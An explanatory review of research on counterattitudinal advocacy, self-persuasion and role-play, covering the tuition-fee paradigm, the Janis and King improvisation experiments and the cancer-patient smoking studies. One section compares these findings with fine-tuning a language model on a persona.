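# Counterattitudinal role-play and self-persuasion, and the comparison with fine-tuning a language model on a persona

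## Arguing against one's own view, and how attitude change is measured

People who argue for a position they do not hold often move some way towards it. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1950s, and one of their standard tasks concerns tuition fees. A student who opposes higher fees reads on a laboratory computer that the university is considering a substantial increase. As a cover story, the student is told that a committee wants arguments on both sides before it makes a recommendation, but already has enough against the increase. The student therefore has five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour, supposedly to be sent straight to the committee. Immediately afterwards, the student rates how far they agree that the university should raise its fees next year, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

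Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, used this topic in 37 of their 39 laboratories. Students' average rating of the unpopular policy was near 1.6 at first and near 2.6 a couple of weeks later, after they had written in favour of it. This was still well below the scale's midpoint of 5, so they remained opposed, but slightly less firmly. "Moving towards" a position usually means a change of about this size.

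*Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a policy, a person or a brand of beer. The evaluation can be favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Counterattitudinal advocacy is speaking or writing in favour of a position one does not hold. Induced compliance, called forced compliance in older texts, is an experimental procedure in which the researcher leads people to act against their attitude in this way and then measures the attitude. Early versions varied what people earned for the act, while later ones varied how free they felt to refuse it (Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, *Cognitive Dissonance*).

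Those terms describe what people do in the laboratory. Self-persuasion is a proposed explanation for what happens next, in which the student's attitude changes because of arguments the student came up with. Ordinary persuasion relies on somebody else's arguments. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, lists some reasons why people's own arguments might work better: people scrutinise their own ideas less than other people's, do not feel pushed, and tend to pick reasons they find compelling. Self-persuasion does not require starting on the opposite side, since someone who already half believes in drinking less can do it too. Nor does it require intending to change one's own mind. Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012), in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, distinguish arguments meant to convince somebody else from arguments people aim at themselves. The tuition essay is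 the first kind, since its supposed reader is the committee.

The student may instead feel uneasy about having argued against a sincere opinion and change the opinion to relieve the unease, which is roughly how cognitive dissonance theory explains the shift. Either self-persuasion or dissonance could explain a one-point rise in a rating, so it helps to know what researchers count as attitude change before asking why it happens.

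### Ratings before and after, and comparisons between groups

The obvious way to measure attitude change is to ask the same question before and after the essay. If a student marks 2 before writing and 4 afterward, the change is +2. Vaidis and colleagues had most of their students fill in the first questionnaire at least a week before the essay, with the tuition question placed among several others on student life so that it would not stand out.

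Other things besides the essay can change a student's rating between the two measurements. Vaidis and colleagues also had a group read about the possible tuition increase but then write about other policies that a future committee might look into. Their ratings of higher fees still rose by an average of 0.47 of a point, compared with 1.00 among students who argued for higher fees and knew they could refuse. Nearly half of the apparent effect therefore occurred without the essay, leaving 0.53 that can be attributed to it. Why ratings rose without the essay is unclear. Reading that their university was taking the increase seriously may have affected the students' answers, as may answering in a laboratory, since most had completed the earlier questionnaire online.

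A no-essay control matters even more when researchers recruit only people with strong views, as Croyle and Cooper did in the 1983 experiment on which the 2024 study was modelled. Some students who give a rating of 1 on one day would have given a 2 or 3 on another, so a researcher who selects everyone with a low rating will include a disproportionate number who were unusually hostile that day. Their next rating will tend to be higher whatever they do in between, an effect called regression to the mean. A control group recruited in the same way shows the same drift, so the researcher can subtract it.

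The alternative is to take one rating, after the essay, and compare people who wrote it with people who did not. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups should start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence that the task had an effect. Much of the older literature uses this design. It takes less work, and participants have not seen the question before. But a difference between the groups does not show which group changed. Vaidis and colleagues think it possible, though unlikely, that people in a control group become more opposed because they resent being given an order, which would produce a difference even if nobody in the other group had changed their attitude.

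The control group's writing task can also distort the comparison. Croyle and Cooper had one of their control groups argue for the side it already favoured. Arguing for one's own view may strengthen it, moving the control group in the opposite direction from the advocates, so the gap between the groups would overstate how much the advocates' attitudes changed. To avoid this, the 2024 study used a neutral essay. It also combined the two designs by comparing how far each group had moved.

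### How change can be imitated

Somebody in authority asks the student for arguments in favour of higher fees, then a minute later the student has to give an opinion on higher fees. The student could easily suspect that the two requests are connected. Psychologists call the cues from which participants guess what an experiment is about demand characteristics. Participants may act on these cues, often without quite noticing. If a student marks 4, the rating alone doesn't show whether they have reconsidered their view of tuition or are just being obliging.

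Researchers use several methods to keep participants from guessing a study's purpose and to identify those who do. In the 2024 study, the essay was one small task in a series, and the experimenters kept a neutral face and followed a script. Where students had the option to refuse, the experimenter did not know whether a given student was writing about tuition or the neutral subject. At the end, the students answered questions about what they thought the purpose was. Raters judged that 411 of the 4,898 recruits had guessed it, and the researchers excluded them. The questions cannot catch a student who guesses the purpose but doesn't say so. The neutral essay does not fully solve the problem either, because only the students asked to argue for higher tuition have that request as a clue.

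A student may also distort the answer slightly out of embarrassment. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, treat the situation as a social predicament. Someone who has just argued for a position they oppose risks looking insincere or foolish to a real or imagined audience, and claiming to like the position is one way to avoid this. The rating then goes up even though the student isn't trying to please the experimenter.

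Selective dropout can also make attitudes appear to change when they haven't. Some students refuse to write in favour of a tuition rise, and others agree but write against it. Researchers traditionally discarded the data from both, which could remove around a fifth of the essay group. Suppose ten students are due to write the essay, five would rate the increase at 1 and five at 3, and the essay has no effect. Their average is 2.0. If two of the students at 1 refuse, the average of the other eight is 2.25. Since hardly anyone in a neutral group has a reason to refuse, the essay group appears to have moved by a quarter of a point, although no one changed their mind.

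Measuring each student twice removes that illusion, because the two refusers are left out of both averages, but some bias remains. Vaidis and colleagues point out that people with the strongest attitudes are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change, so excluding them leaves a sample that is easier to persuade. Their main analysis therefore kept everyone assigned to a group, including students who wrote the wrong essay or none.

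### Cohen's d

Researchers have measured attitudes on scales with anything from 5 to 61 points, and a one-point shift means something different on each. To compare experiments they usually convert the result into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average, and pooling combines the spread of the two groups:

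$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{s_p},\qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

In an invented example with two groups of 40 students, those who wrote for the tuition rise have a mean rating of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9, and those who wrote a neutral essay have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7. Because the groups are equal in size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of 1.9² and 1.7², or about 1.80. The means differ by 0.9, so *d* = 0.9 / 1.80 = 0.50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average advocate is more favourable to the rise than about 69 per cent of the neutral writers. Vaidis and colleagues cite two estimates of the typical effect in social psychology, 0.43 and 0.30. In their own study, the difference between students who argued for the policy and students who wrote on a neutral subject was 0.53 points, which gives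 a *d* of 0.31.

*d* is the shift in attitude divided by the standard deviation. When nearly everyone in a sample agrees, the standard deviation is small, so a modest shift gives a large *d*. Students mostly agree about tuition fees, for example, so a *d* of 0.5 on that topic may represent a shift of fewer points on the scale than a *d* of 0.5 on a topic that divides them.

### A changed rating and a changed disposition

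Suppose an experiment has a good control group, no dropout and no suspicious participants, and the advocates still score a point higher on the attitude scale. They marked that scale within minutes of listing arguments for one side, and psychologists disagree about what such a rating reflects. Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them, but some researchers hold that people construct an attitude each time they need one. If so, a student who has just spent five minutes on the case for higher fees will naturally construct a more favourable attitude, and may construct the old one again next week when those arguments are no longer in mind.

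A disposition is a standing tendency to evaluate and act in a certain way. Evidence that advocacy has changed a disposition could be that the new attitude lasts, extends to topics the essay did not mention, or affects what the person does. The first and third correspond to what Tormala and Rucker call attitude strength, which they define as an attitude's durability and impact. For the student, a changed disposition might mean giving the higher rating a month later to a stranger unconnected with the experiment, becoming more willing to accept other charges on students, or declining to sign a petition against the increase. The 2024 study took its rating directly after the essay, so it cannot show whether any such change occurred.

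Tormala and Rucker also describe the psychologist Herbert Kelman's older distinction between compliance and internalisation. People who comply do what others want in order to gain approval or avoid punishment, and need not believe in it. For example, a participant might choose a rating on a scale just to please the researcher. People who have internalised an idea act on it because it fits their values, and they continue to do so when nobody else is there.

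Attitude ratings can fail to match behaviour, but a single act is also a poor gauge of an attitude. Salazar's (1984) master's thesis, *Vested Interest and Role-Playing*, which used a tuition increase as its issue, found that participants contradicted the attitudes they had reported in the laboratory once they had a real chance to act outside it. Tormala and Rucker recount a 1974 study in which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen asked people how favourable they were to being religious and then about 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals. The attitude predicted individual behaviours poorly but their total very well. A student who argues for higher fees and then signs a petition against them may therefore still have changed somewhat.

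Behaviour can also change without a change in the attitude behind it, so measuring only behaviour can miss a difference in attitude. *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on compliance with a rule. People followed the rule more often both when they were given arguments for it and when they thought of their own, but only those who thought of their own rated the rule as more important than a control group did.

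### Language models, personas and fine-tuning

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training the model on huge collections of writing. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer users. It can adopt a persona, or consistent character. If a user asks it to reply as a Victorian butler, or as a university treasurer who wants higher fees, it will usually stay in character for the rest of the conversation. Its default dispositions are how it tends to answer and act when no prompt assigns it a persona.

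Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. A developer might gather several thousand questions, each paired with an answer that the treasurer would give, and adjust the model's weights to make such answers more likely. Asking for the treasurer in a prompt does not change the weights. It has an in-context effect, meaning that earlier text influences later text only within the same conversation. Changed weights affect every later conversation, including those in which nobody has mentioned a treasurer.

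Fine-tuning a language model on a persona resembles asking a student to argue against their own view. In both cases, someone elicits words that would not have come by default, then asks what else has changed. Does training a model to produce a persona's words change the model in the way that arguing for a position supposedly changes the student? One difference is that the student composes the arguments, while the answers used in fine-tuning may come from another writer or model.

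The tests for a changed disposition also apply to a fine-tuned model, but their relative importance differs. Durability is a demanding test for a student but an easy one for a model, because its new weights don't change until someone trains it again. It is much more informative to test how the model answers with no persona in the prompt, on subjects absent from the training examples, and how it behaves when given a task instead of being asked for an opinion. The counterpart of the neutral essay is a second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on a similar amount of text unrelated to the persona.

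## Improvised speeches: the Janis and King experiments

Someone who argues for higher fees has to find the arguments and put them into words, while someone who reads the same case only has to follow it. In the early 1950s the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King wanted to know whether this difference affects people's opinions. According to Joseph's *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* (1970), they had noticed that debaters often came to accept a side they had initially disagreed with, and they knew of a 1921 report that morale had improved among men who took an Army public-speaking course. But debaters also read and hear a great deal about their assigned side, and that alone might explain the change. Janis and King therefore compared people who spoke with people who only listened, keeping the arguments the same for both.

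### Speakers and listeners

In *The Influence of Role-Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), Janis and King first gave participants a questionnaire that asked for three forecasts: the number of commercial cinemas in business three years later, the size of that year's meat supply, and the date of a cure for the common cold. They then prepared a message on each topic that contradicted the participants' answers. About a month after the questionnaire, each participant gave an informal talk on one topic, playing the part of a sincere advocate, and listened to other people's talks on the remaining two. After the third talk, everyone answered the original questions again, mixed with some filler items.

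On cinemas and meat, speakers changed their forecasts significantly more than listeners. On the cold cure, both changed by about the same amount, although speaking tended to make people who had changed their estimate more confident in the new one. Because everyone spoke on one topic and listened on two, it is hard to attribute the speakers' larger changes on cinemas and meat to their being easier to persuade in general.

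However, these were forecasts, and few people have strong feelings about how many cinemas there will be in three years. A participant who gave a talk predicting many closures and then lowered their own estimate had revised a guess, which is easier than coming to favour a policy one dislikes. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to evaluative attitudes. Theory does not settle this either. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* (Sarup, 1981) points out that cognitive dissonance theory and two of its rivals make competing predictions about how an issue's importance affects the difference between role-playing and passive exposure.

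According to Tate's 1970 doctoral thesis, *A Comparison of the Relative Immunizing Effect of Counterattitudinal Advocacy*, speakers on the cold-cure topic improvised less than speakers on the other topics, were less satisfied with their performance and said the topic was harder to present. Perhaps speakers change their minds because they invent arguments, and these speakers had invented too few. But people may instead be persuaded by feeling they have performed well, or the case about colds may have been less convincing when spoken. Janis and King had not assigned speakers to improvise or not, so their first experiment could not separate these possibilities.

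### Improvising and reading aloud

King and Janis's second experiment, published in 1956, varied improvisation directly. Some participants made up a talk in their own words, some read a prepared script aloud, and others read it silently. The improvisers' opinions moved further towards the assigned position than those of the participants who read aloud, who only had to think about their delivery.

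Those who improvised and those who read aloud both spoke the case and played the part of someone who believed it. If speaking the words were enough, the two groups should have changed equally. The improvisers changed more, which suggests that composing the arguments matters. The experiment is therefore relevant to whether it matters if a language model's fine-tuning examples come from the model itself or from elsewhere.

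King and Janis suggested that improvising reduces "the intensity of those internal responses which normally interfere with the acceptance" of a persuasive message. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, explains that they meant worries about what would follow from accepting the message, distrust of its source, and counterarguing (silently thinking of objections). On this account, a listener who hears that higher fees would pay for more teachers can immediately think, "They'd spend it on a new sports hall," but an improvising speaker has less opportunity to object because they have to come up with the next sentence.

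### From composing an argument to accepting it

Improvising could change opinions by reducing objections. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, lists five other explanations that psychologists had proposed by then. Four of them concern the arguments themselves. More than one of these four may be true, and they would operate at successive stages of writing an essay.

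Once the student agrees to argue for higher fees, they search their memory for points in favour and neglect points against, a process called biased scanning. The student may remember an overcrowded seminar or a library that closes early, and overlook the friend who had to take a second job to pay the existing fees.

The student then chooses among these points and puts them into words. In the next mechanism, which Greenwald calls hand-tailoring, people may be able to compose a message that suits their own beliefs unusually well. A student who cares about small classes will probably write about them, while a stranger writing for that student might begin with the university's building repairs, which the student doesn't care about.

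Once people have written arguments down, they may accept them more readily because they believe they thought of them. The student might distrust a leaflet from the university's finance office that makes the point about class sizes, but has no such reason to distrust a point that came to mind unprompted.

The remaining mechanism is selective learning. Playing an advocate may lead people to pay more attention to arguments for the assigned side, or to remember them better. If a student then fills in the attitude scale based on the points that come to mind, and four out of five favour higher fees, the rating will probably go up.

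Greenwald and Albert's *Acceptance and Recall of Improvised Arguments* (1968) tested whether people treat their own arguments differently from other people's. Participants remembered more of the arguments they had improvised than of those another participant had written, and they rated their own as more original. The better recall fits selective learning, and the originality ratings fit the idea that people favour their own arguments. However, people could remember their arguments well without being persuaded by them. Later, Little examined whether recall could explain attitude change in two experiments and found that it did not.

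Greenwald's fifth hypothesis is cognitive dissonance, which may come from the effort of arguing as well as from the inconsistency. That explanation doesn't depend on how good the arguments are.

### Expecting to argue

If people's opinions change only after they compose arguments, telling them they will soon write an essay should have no effect. Greenwald tested this with psychology students at Ohio State University. The students first said whether they thought college education should be general or should prepare people for a particular career. A booklet then told them which side they would have to defend in short essays. They had fifteen minutes to judge a list of arguments from both sides, then gave their opinion again on a scale from 0 to 20, and the experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay.

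In a preliminary experiment, Greenwald asked 66 students to consider how relevant each argument was to their essay. He worried that they would therefore approve of any argument they could use, or would guess what the study was about. In the main experiment, he asked 50 different students to judge whether each of ten arguments was valid, regardless of which side it supported. Another 48 students judged the same arguments without expecting to write anything.

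Greenwald scored each student's judgments from −10 (accepting every argument for general education and rejecting every argument for career preparation) to +10 (the reverse). The table shows the difference between the two camps' average scores in each condition.

| What the students expected to do | Gap between the camps in judging the arguments | Gap between the camps in final opinion |
|---|---|---|
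| Argue for their own side | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Write nothing | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Argue for the other side | 1.7 | 3.0 |

People ordinarily judged arguments for their own side more favourably (middle row). Students who expected to argue for the other side accepted about as many arguments from that side as from their own. Their final opinions were also closer together.

Greenwald concluded that "biased scanning" is a poor name for this, because the students preparing to argue against their own view judged the evidence even-handedly, while those preparing to defend it were biased. This objection applies to how people evaluate arguments they are given. The experiment didn't test whether people search their own memories one-sidedly, as in the example of the overcrowded seminar, because nobody had to search for anything. When Alan Elms and Janis used the term in 1965, they included both a search for supporting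 arguments and an open-minded appraisal of the arguments found.

The change in opinion is less certain than the change in how students judged the arguments. Students who favoured general education but expected to argue for career preparation ended up 2.6 points closer to career preparation than similar students who expected to write nothing. In the opposite group the difference was 0.2. These groups had 13 and 10 members, and the narrowing of the gap between their opinions, from 5.8 to 3.0, fell just short of statistical significance. The preliminary experiment suggested instead that most of the effect came from students becoming more extreme when they expected to defend their own side.

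In both experiments, the final opinions of people assigned to opposite sides differed by about two points, a Cohen's *d* of between 0.5 and 0.6. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.31 in the 2024 tuition study, which compared advocates with people who had written about something neutral. Greenwald compared people preparing to argue for opposite sides, so movement by either group toward its assigned side widened the difference.

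The students had not yet produced any arguments, so three of the mechanisms (hand-tailoring, self as source and selective learning) cannot easily explain Greenwald's results. Dissonance is not an obvious explanation either, because the students had no choice about their side and had not yet argued for it. However, Greenwald could not rule out that they silently rehearsed their essays while reading the list, in which case all three mechanisms could help explain the results.

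The timing of the assignment seems to matter too. Little reports that people did not become more even-handed when Greenwald gave them the opposing arguments just before telling them which side they would take. This suggests that the assignment affects how people receive new arguments more than how they view arguments they have already judged. Greenwald had raised a similar possibility in 1969, that open-mindedness may be of little use on a familiar issue because people learned their objections long ago. For example, a student who has followed the dispute over fees for years may already have a reply to every argument in favour.

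### When improvising made little difference

Improvising a speech is harder than reading one, so the effort might be what changes people's minds. In 1965 Philip Zimbardo tested this by playing participants' voices back to them after a short or a long delay as they spoke. The long delay made speaking harder, because people tend to stumble when they hear what they were saying a moment ago. According to Little, Zimbardo gave participants either a more active or a more passive role in presenting material they disagreed with, and those under the more effortful delay changed their attitudes more. Zimbardo proposed that people justify the effort to themselves by valuing the position they worked to present.

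Little suspected that the delay instead made it harder to think of objections. The idea came partly from a 1970 study by Robert Osterhouse and Timothy Brock, in which participants listened to a message in favour of higher tuition fees while calling out the sequence of flashes on a panel of lights. The more the lights distracted them, the fewer counterarguments they produced and the more they favoured the increase. Little reasoned that giving a speech might be similarly distracting, in which case people who improvise should produce fewer counterarguments than people who read.

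Little's first experiment had people either improvise a speech or read the material, with or without a 0.42-second delay in hearing their own voices. Improvising did not change attitudes more than reading did, and the improvisers tended to produce more counterarguments. The delay had no overall effect, but it was associated with more attitude change among men and less among women, which neither Zimbardo nor Little had predicted.

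In Little's second experiment, people improvised a letter or read one, and half of each group were told to think of counterarguments. Improvising changed attitudes more than reading did among people given that instruction, but there was no difference among the rest. This is surprising if improvising works by suppressing counterarguments, because asking for them should have weakened the effect. Among people given the instruction, improvisers also produced about as many counterarguments as readers did.

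Little tentatively suggested that improvising works better only when people think the person making the request doesn't want to exploit them. A researcher who invites objections presumably seems less like someone trying to persuade them. Little arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. The two experiments are a fairly clear test of the original idea that improvisers change their minds because they are too busy to object, and they don't give it much support.

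In Tate's own experiment, the more active group also changed their attitudes no more than the less active group. Tate asked students at Central Michigan University to support a rule requiring undergraduates to live on campus. Students in the active group received eleven sentences, each with a gap, and filled each gap with one of two strongly worded options, such as "strongly like" or "like very much". They then put the sentences in the order they thought most persuasive and copied out the result under their own names. The other group read the same sentences with the gaps already filled and underlined the passages they found most persuasive.

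Tate explained this by how people attribute causes to their own behaviour, but the task alone may explain it. Students who fill gaps in somebody else's sentences improvise very little. They can't search their memories for their own reasons or adapt the case to their own concerns, while underlining requires readers to think about which arguments are good. If composing arguments is what matters, as King and Janis's experiment suggests, the two groups in Tate's study should have changed by similar amounts.

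*Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* is harder to reconcile with King and Janis's explanation. In this experiment, people gave a speech against their own views. Participants with a strong need for other people's approval tended to improvise a lot, yet they changed their attitudes less than participants with a weak need for approval, both immediately and two weeks later. People who had no choice about giving the speech also tended to improvise a lot, but choice made no significant difference to attitude change. The result shows that speakers can improvise a lot without being much persuaded by their own speech, although people who want approval may improvise to impress the researcher and may differ from other people in many other ways.

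These experiments suggest that the advantage of improvising depends on circumstances. The evidence for it is strongest where researchers assigned some people to compose their own case and others to recite one, as King and Janis did. Even with that design, Little's first study is a reason not to expect the advantage every time.

### After the speech

Most of these researchers measured opinions only within minutes of the task, while the new arguments were still fresh. William Watts (1967) measured them again six weeks later. As Tate describes the experiment, each participant wrote an essay on one topic, read essays on two others, and then answered an opinion questionnaire. At the follow-up, participants answered the questionnaire again and tried to recall the topics and which side they had taken. Their opinions on the topic they had written about had become more favourable to the side they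 had argued for, while their opinions on the topics they had read about had slipped back.

Tate objects that the study cannot compare writing with reading because Watts did not measure opinions before the essays. That is a fair criticism of any claim about how much people changed on the first day. It matters less for later changes, since Watts could compare each person's opinion at the end of the session with their opinion six weeks later.

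A bigger complication is that, during those six weeks, people were more likely to report discussing or reading about a topic if they had written about it. The essay may have had a lasting effect by itself, or it may have made people curious about the topic, and their reading and conversations then sustained the effect. Either would count in practice as a lasting effect of writing, but only the first would mean that the original arguments had remained persuasive on their own.

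Two earlier studies also suggest that taking part has a delayed advantage. Frances Culbertson (1957) measured attitudes seven to ten days after a role-play and found the most change among those who had played a part, less among those who had watched, and least among people who had done neither. Leonard Mitnick and Elliott McGinnies (1958) showed a film to several groups and had some of them discuss it for half an hour. Attitudes changed by about the same amount in both kinds of group at first, but a month later only the viewers who had not discussed the film had moved significantly back towards their earlier attitudes. The discussions were ordinary ones in which nobody had to argue for an assigned side, so the study shows only that talking about a message can help its effect last.

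Kidron (1977), in *The Effectiveness of Experiential Methods in Training and Education*, reviewed role-play in training and was less optimistic. Kidron concluded that it produces relatively short-lived and limited changes in attitude, and that researchers had yet to show that it changes behaviour. This conclusion covers a wide range of exercises, including ones in which supervisors practised holding meetings, so it doesn't directly contradict Watts. Kidron also describes a 1973 review by Virginia Ingersoll, who found that the effects of role-playing did not extend much beyond the role-playing situation. Ingersoll suggested that people may simply learn which answers are socially desirable and give them on a questionnaire without feeling any differently.

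According to Kidron's summary of Janis, the change lasts only if people care about the issue, take part voluntarily, and have a real opportunity to use what they know to think up good arguments. If they care only slightly, any change will be brief, however large it is at first. By that standard, the cinema and meat talks were not a promising way to produce lasting change, and Janis and King measured opinions only at the end of the session.

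### When a person's own arguments are weak

People can think up good arguments only if they have some to draw on. William McGuire's research in the early 1960s illustrates this with cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that people almost never hear them questioned, such as the idea that one should brush one's teeth after every meal. McGuire asked some people to prepare their own defence of a truism and gave others a defence to read. When a message later attacked the belief, those who had read a defence resisted it better. Tate's explanation is that people are at a disadvantage when they have to produce arguments they have never had to consider.

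These people were defending something they already believed, so the task was not counterattitudinal, but the same difficulty can arise when people argue against their own views. The speakers on the cold cure found their topic hard to present and gained no clear advantage from speaking. Similarly, a student who can think of only one weak reason for raising fees may become more convinced that the fees should stay as they are.

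In more recent experiments, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012) found that the effect of arguing for a position depends on both the intended audience and the person's starting attitude. People who opposed the position changed their attitudes more when they tried to convince themselves than when they tried to convince somebody else. The reverse was true for people who already agreed with it. The researchers' explanation was that people work harder on an argument when they expect its audience to need convincing, and someone who opposes higher fees needs more convincing than someone who supports them. The tuition essay, addressed to a committee, may therefore be a relatively weak way of getting students to persuade themselves.

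The point of view people argue from also matters. A student asked to argue for higher fees, for example, might first imagine being someone who supports them. In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (2019), Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker reported three experiments with about 2,700 participants. People who took an opponent's perspective before listing arguments became less receptive to the opposing view, and changed their attitudes less, than people who only listed arguments.

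The researchers traced this to values. People who imagine an opponent tend to write what they think that person would say, so their arguments appeal to values they do not hold themselves. A student who cares mainly about equality might, as an imagined supporter of higher fees, write that people should pay for what they use. Arguing in their own way, the same student might have written that richer families could pay more and fund places for poorer ones. The second argument is more likely to persuade the student, as one would expect if hand-tailoring contributes to self-persuasion. Consistent with this, the loss was smaller when participants imagined an opponent whose values were otherwise similar to their own.

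## Smokers who played cancer patients

A student who imagines being a supporter of higher fees imagines having different opinions. People can also imagine being somebody in different circumstances, such as a smoker who has just learned that she has lung cancer. This patient can have the same opinions as the smoker playing her, since many smokers already agree that cigarettes are dangerous.

Irving Janis had run the improvised-speech experiments with King. In 1965 he and Leon Mann asked young women who smoked to act out this situation, a method psychologists call emotional role-play. As Joseph explains, Janis and Mann had noticed that people sometimes gave up smoking after meeting someone with cancer, partly because they realised it could happen to them too. They thought acting the part of a patient might have a similar effect, by making it harder for a smoker to treat the danger as remote.

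### Five scenes with a doctor

Twenty-six women aged 18 to 23 volunteered for the study, apparently without knowing that it concerned smoking. Fourteen of them played a patient, with an experimenter as the doctor. In the first scene, the woman sat in a waiting room and spoke her thoughts aloud. The doctor then told her the diagnosis, and she spoke her thoughts aloud again while he telephoned for a hospital bed. They then discussed the arrangements for her stay and, finally, what causes lung cancer. The other twelve women listened to a recording of a session, so they heard the same information without acting.

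According to Joseph, the women who played patients reported much more fear and anxiety than the listeners, changed their attitudes to smoking much more, and cut down further. Schwartz (1969), in *A Critical Review and Evaluation of Smoking Control Methods*, reports that the role-players' daily smoking fell by 10.5 cigarettes and the listeners' by 4.8. Kidron describes the fall in smoking as not significant, but Schwartz describes the difference between the groups as significant. Schwartz is probably right, since Joseph also reports a marked difference in behaviour.

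The listeners' reduction was nearly half as large as the role-players'. A recording about lung cancer could well make people smoke less, and so could knowing that a researcher will ask about their smoking. Subtracting the listeners' reduction leaves 5.7 cigarettes a day to attribute to playing the patient. But unlike the listeners, the role-players spoke, made up their lines and had an experimenter's full attention, and they were also more frightened. Perhaps a sufficiently frightening recording would have worked just as well.

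Schwartz left the experiment out of a survey of 62 smoking programmes because Janis and Mann had not reported how many women stopped completely. An average fall of 10.5 cigarettes could mean that all the role-players smoked about half a pack less, or that a few heavy smokers gave up and the rest hardly changed. The difference matters because people who only cut down tend to return to their old habits. Schwartz cites a report that half of those who cut down had relapsed within three months, compared with 9 per cent of those who had stopped.

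### Eighteen months later

Mann and Janis (1968) found that the effect lasted, although one might expect from those figures that most of it would disappear within a year. They interviewed women from the original experiment over eighteen months, and those who had played patients consistently reported smoking less than those who had heard the recording.

During this time the US Surgeon General's report on the harms of smoking received wide publicity. Joseph says that both groups appeared to cut down further in response, while smokers who had attended neither kind of session cut down only temporarily. The sessions may therefore have had a lasting effect partly by changing how the women responded to later news, much as Watts's essay writers went on to read about and discuss their topics. But the listeners responded to the report too, so this did not require acting a part.

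Joseph does not say how many of the 26 women the interviewers reached. In a group of fourteen, missing two or three who had gone back to a pack a day would noticeably lower the average. Schwartz gives an example of how incomplete follow-up can mislead. A Stockholm clinic reported, from a selected group, that 61 per cent of its patients had given up smoking. Norwegian researchers who followed up the same programme put the figure at 23 per cent.

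The women also reported their own cigarette counts, and embarrassment can distort these as easily as it can distort attitude ratings. A woman who has spent an hour acting out a cancer diagnosis in front of a researcher has more reason than one who only listened to understate how much she still smokes. A self-reported count is still better evidence about behaviour than a rating of how harmful smoking is, because it refers to something a person has done.

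The persistence is also surprising because Janis and Mann's volunteers played patients for only an hour, whereas people who leave a role they have held for much longer can return to their earlier attitudes. In 1956 Seymour Lieberman published a study of 2,354 factory workers, of whom 23 later became foremen and 35 became union stewards. Joseph reports that their earlier attitudes did little to predict who would get these jobs. After taking the jobs, the foremen became more favourable to management and the stewards more favourable to the union. Foremen who later lost the job tended to return to their earlier attitudes, while those who kept it did not. The workers did not get these jobs at random, but the reversals suggest that a role can influence people mainly while they hold it.

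### Frightening people or giving them arguments

If playing a patient does make people smoke less, the arguments made during the scenes could be the reason. The patient and doctor discuss what causes lung cancer, and the patient has to find her own words, which helped in some of the improvised-speech experiments. Mann tested this explanation in 1967 by giving each of 64 men and women one of three roles. In the fear version, they played lung cancer patients whose doctor advised immediate hospital treatment and surgery. In the shame version, they played patients addicted to tobacco, in a scene meant to shame them into stopping. In the cognitive version, they argued that smokers should quit.

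The cognitive version, the closest of the three to the tuition essay, had little effect on how much people wanted to change their smoking. The shame version had a moderate effect and the fear version a comparatively large one, though the difference between them was not significant. These results make it unlikely that Janis and Mann's role-players changed mainly because they had composed good arguments, and suggest that fear isn't the only emotion that can produce the effect. Talking may still contribute. Mann also varied how much participants had to say, and the men who had to say more generally showed a greater change in their wish to cut down.

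The results for smoking itself were less clear. People in the fear version tended to report smoking fewer cigarettes afterwards, but not significantly fewer than either of the other groups. With roughly twenty people in each version, Mann could easily have missed a real difference. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that fear makes people want to cut down on smoking than that it makes them do so.

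Alan Elms (1966) had more success with arguments. Elms randomly assigned 80 smokers either to play a non-smoker trying to persuade other smokers to stop, or to listen to someone else do so. Attitudes changed in both groups, and the change persisted at a later test. Among the men who played the non-smoker, those who were better at vividly imagining themselves in another person's position had changed more by then, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.18 among the men who listened.

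None of the other personality measures predicted the men's later attitude change, and testing several measures makes a chance finding more likely. But if the result is real, arguing a case and imagining a situation are not sharply distinct. Some people given an argument to deliver will also imagine being the person who believes it, and they may change the most.

Two small studies repeated the cancer-patient scenes. In 1968 Nancy Streltzer and Glen Koch had 20 women play the patient and compared them with a control group of 10. The role-players changed more in both their attitudes and their reported smoking. Some acted opposite a male doctor and others opposite a woman of lower professional status. Those who acted with the doctor changed their attitudes more, but their smoking did not change more. Who is asking may affect people's ratings more than their habits, but there was only one experimenter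 of each kind, so the difference could be due to something else about those two people.

Takahasi (1977), in *The Effect of Empathic Contact in Emotional Role-Playing*, studied 30 Japanese women students who smoked. Those who played patients changed their attitudes and behaviour more than those who watched a videotape, and maintained the change better. The effect depended on the women's anxiety, not their fear, so a more frightening scene might not work better. Role-play also worked better for women who saw a large gap between who they were and who they wanted to be.

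There appears to be no modern replication, and Takahasi's study may be the latest direct attempt. These studies, the original experiment and Mann's comparison of the three parts had only 150 participants in total. Their results fairly consistently show that acting out an illness changes attitudes more than hearing about it does. The evidence that people then smoke less is weaker, and a new study could improve on it by testing participants' breath or saliva for signs of smoking.

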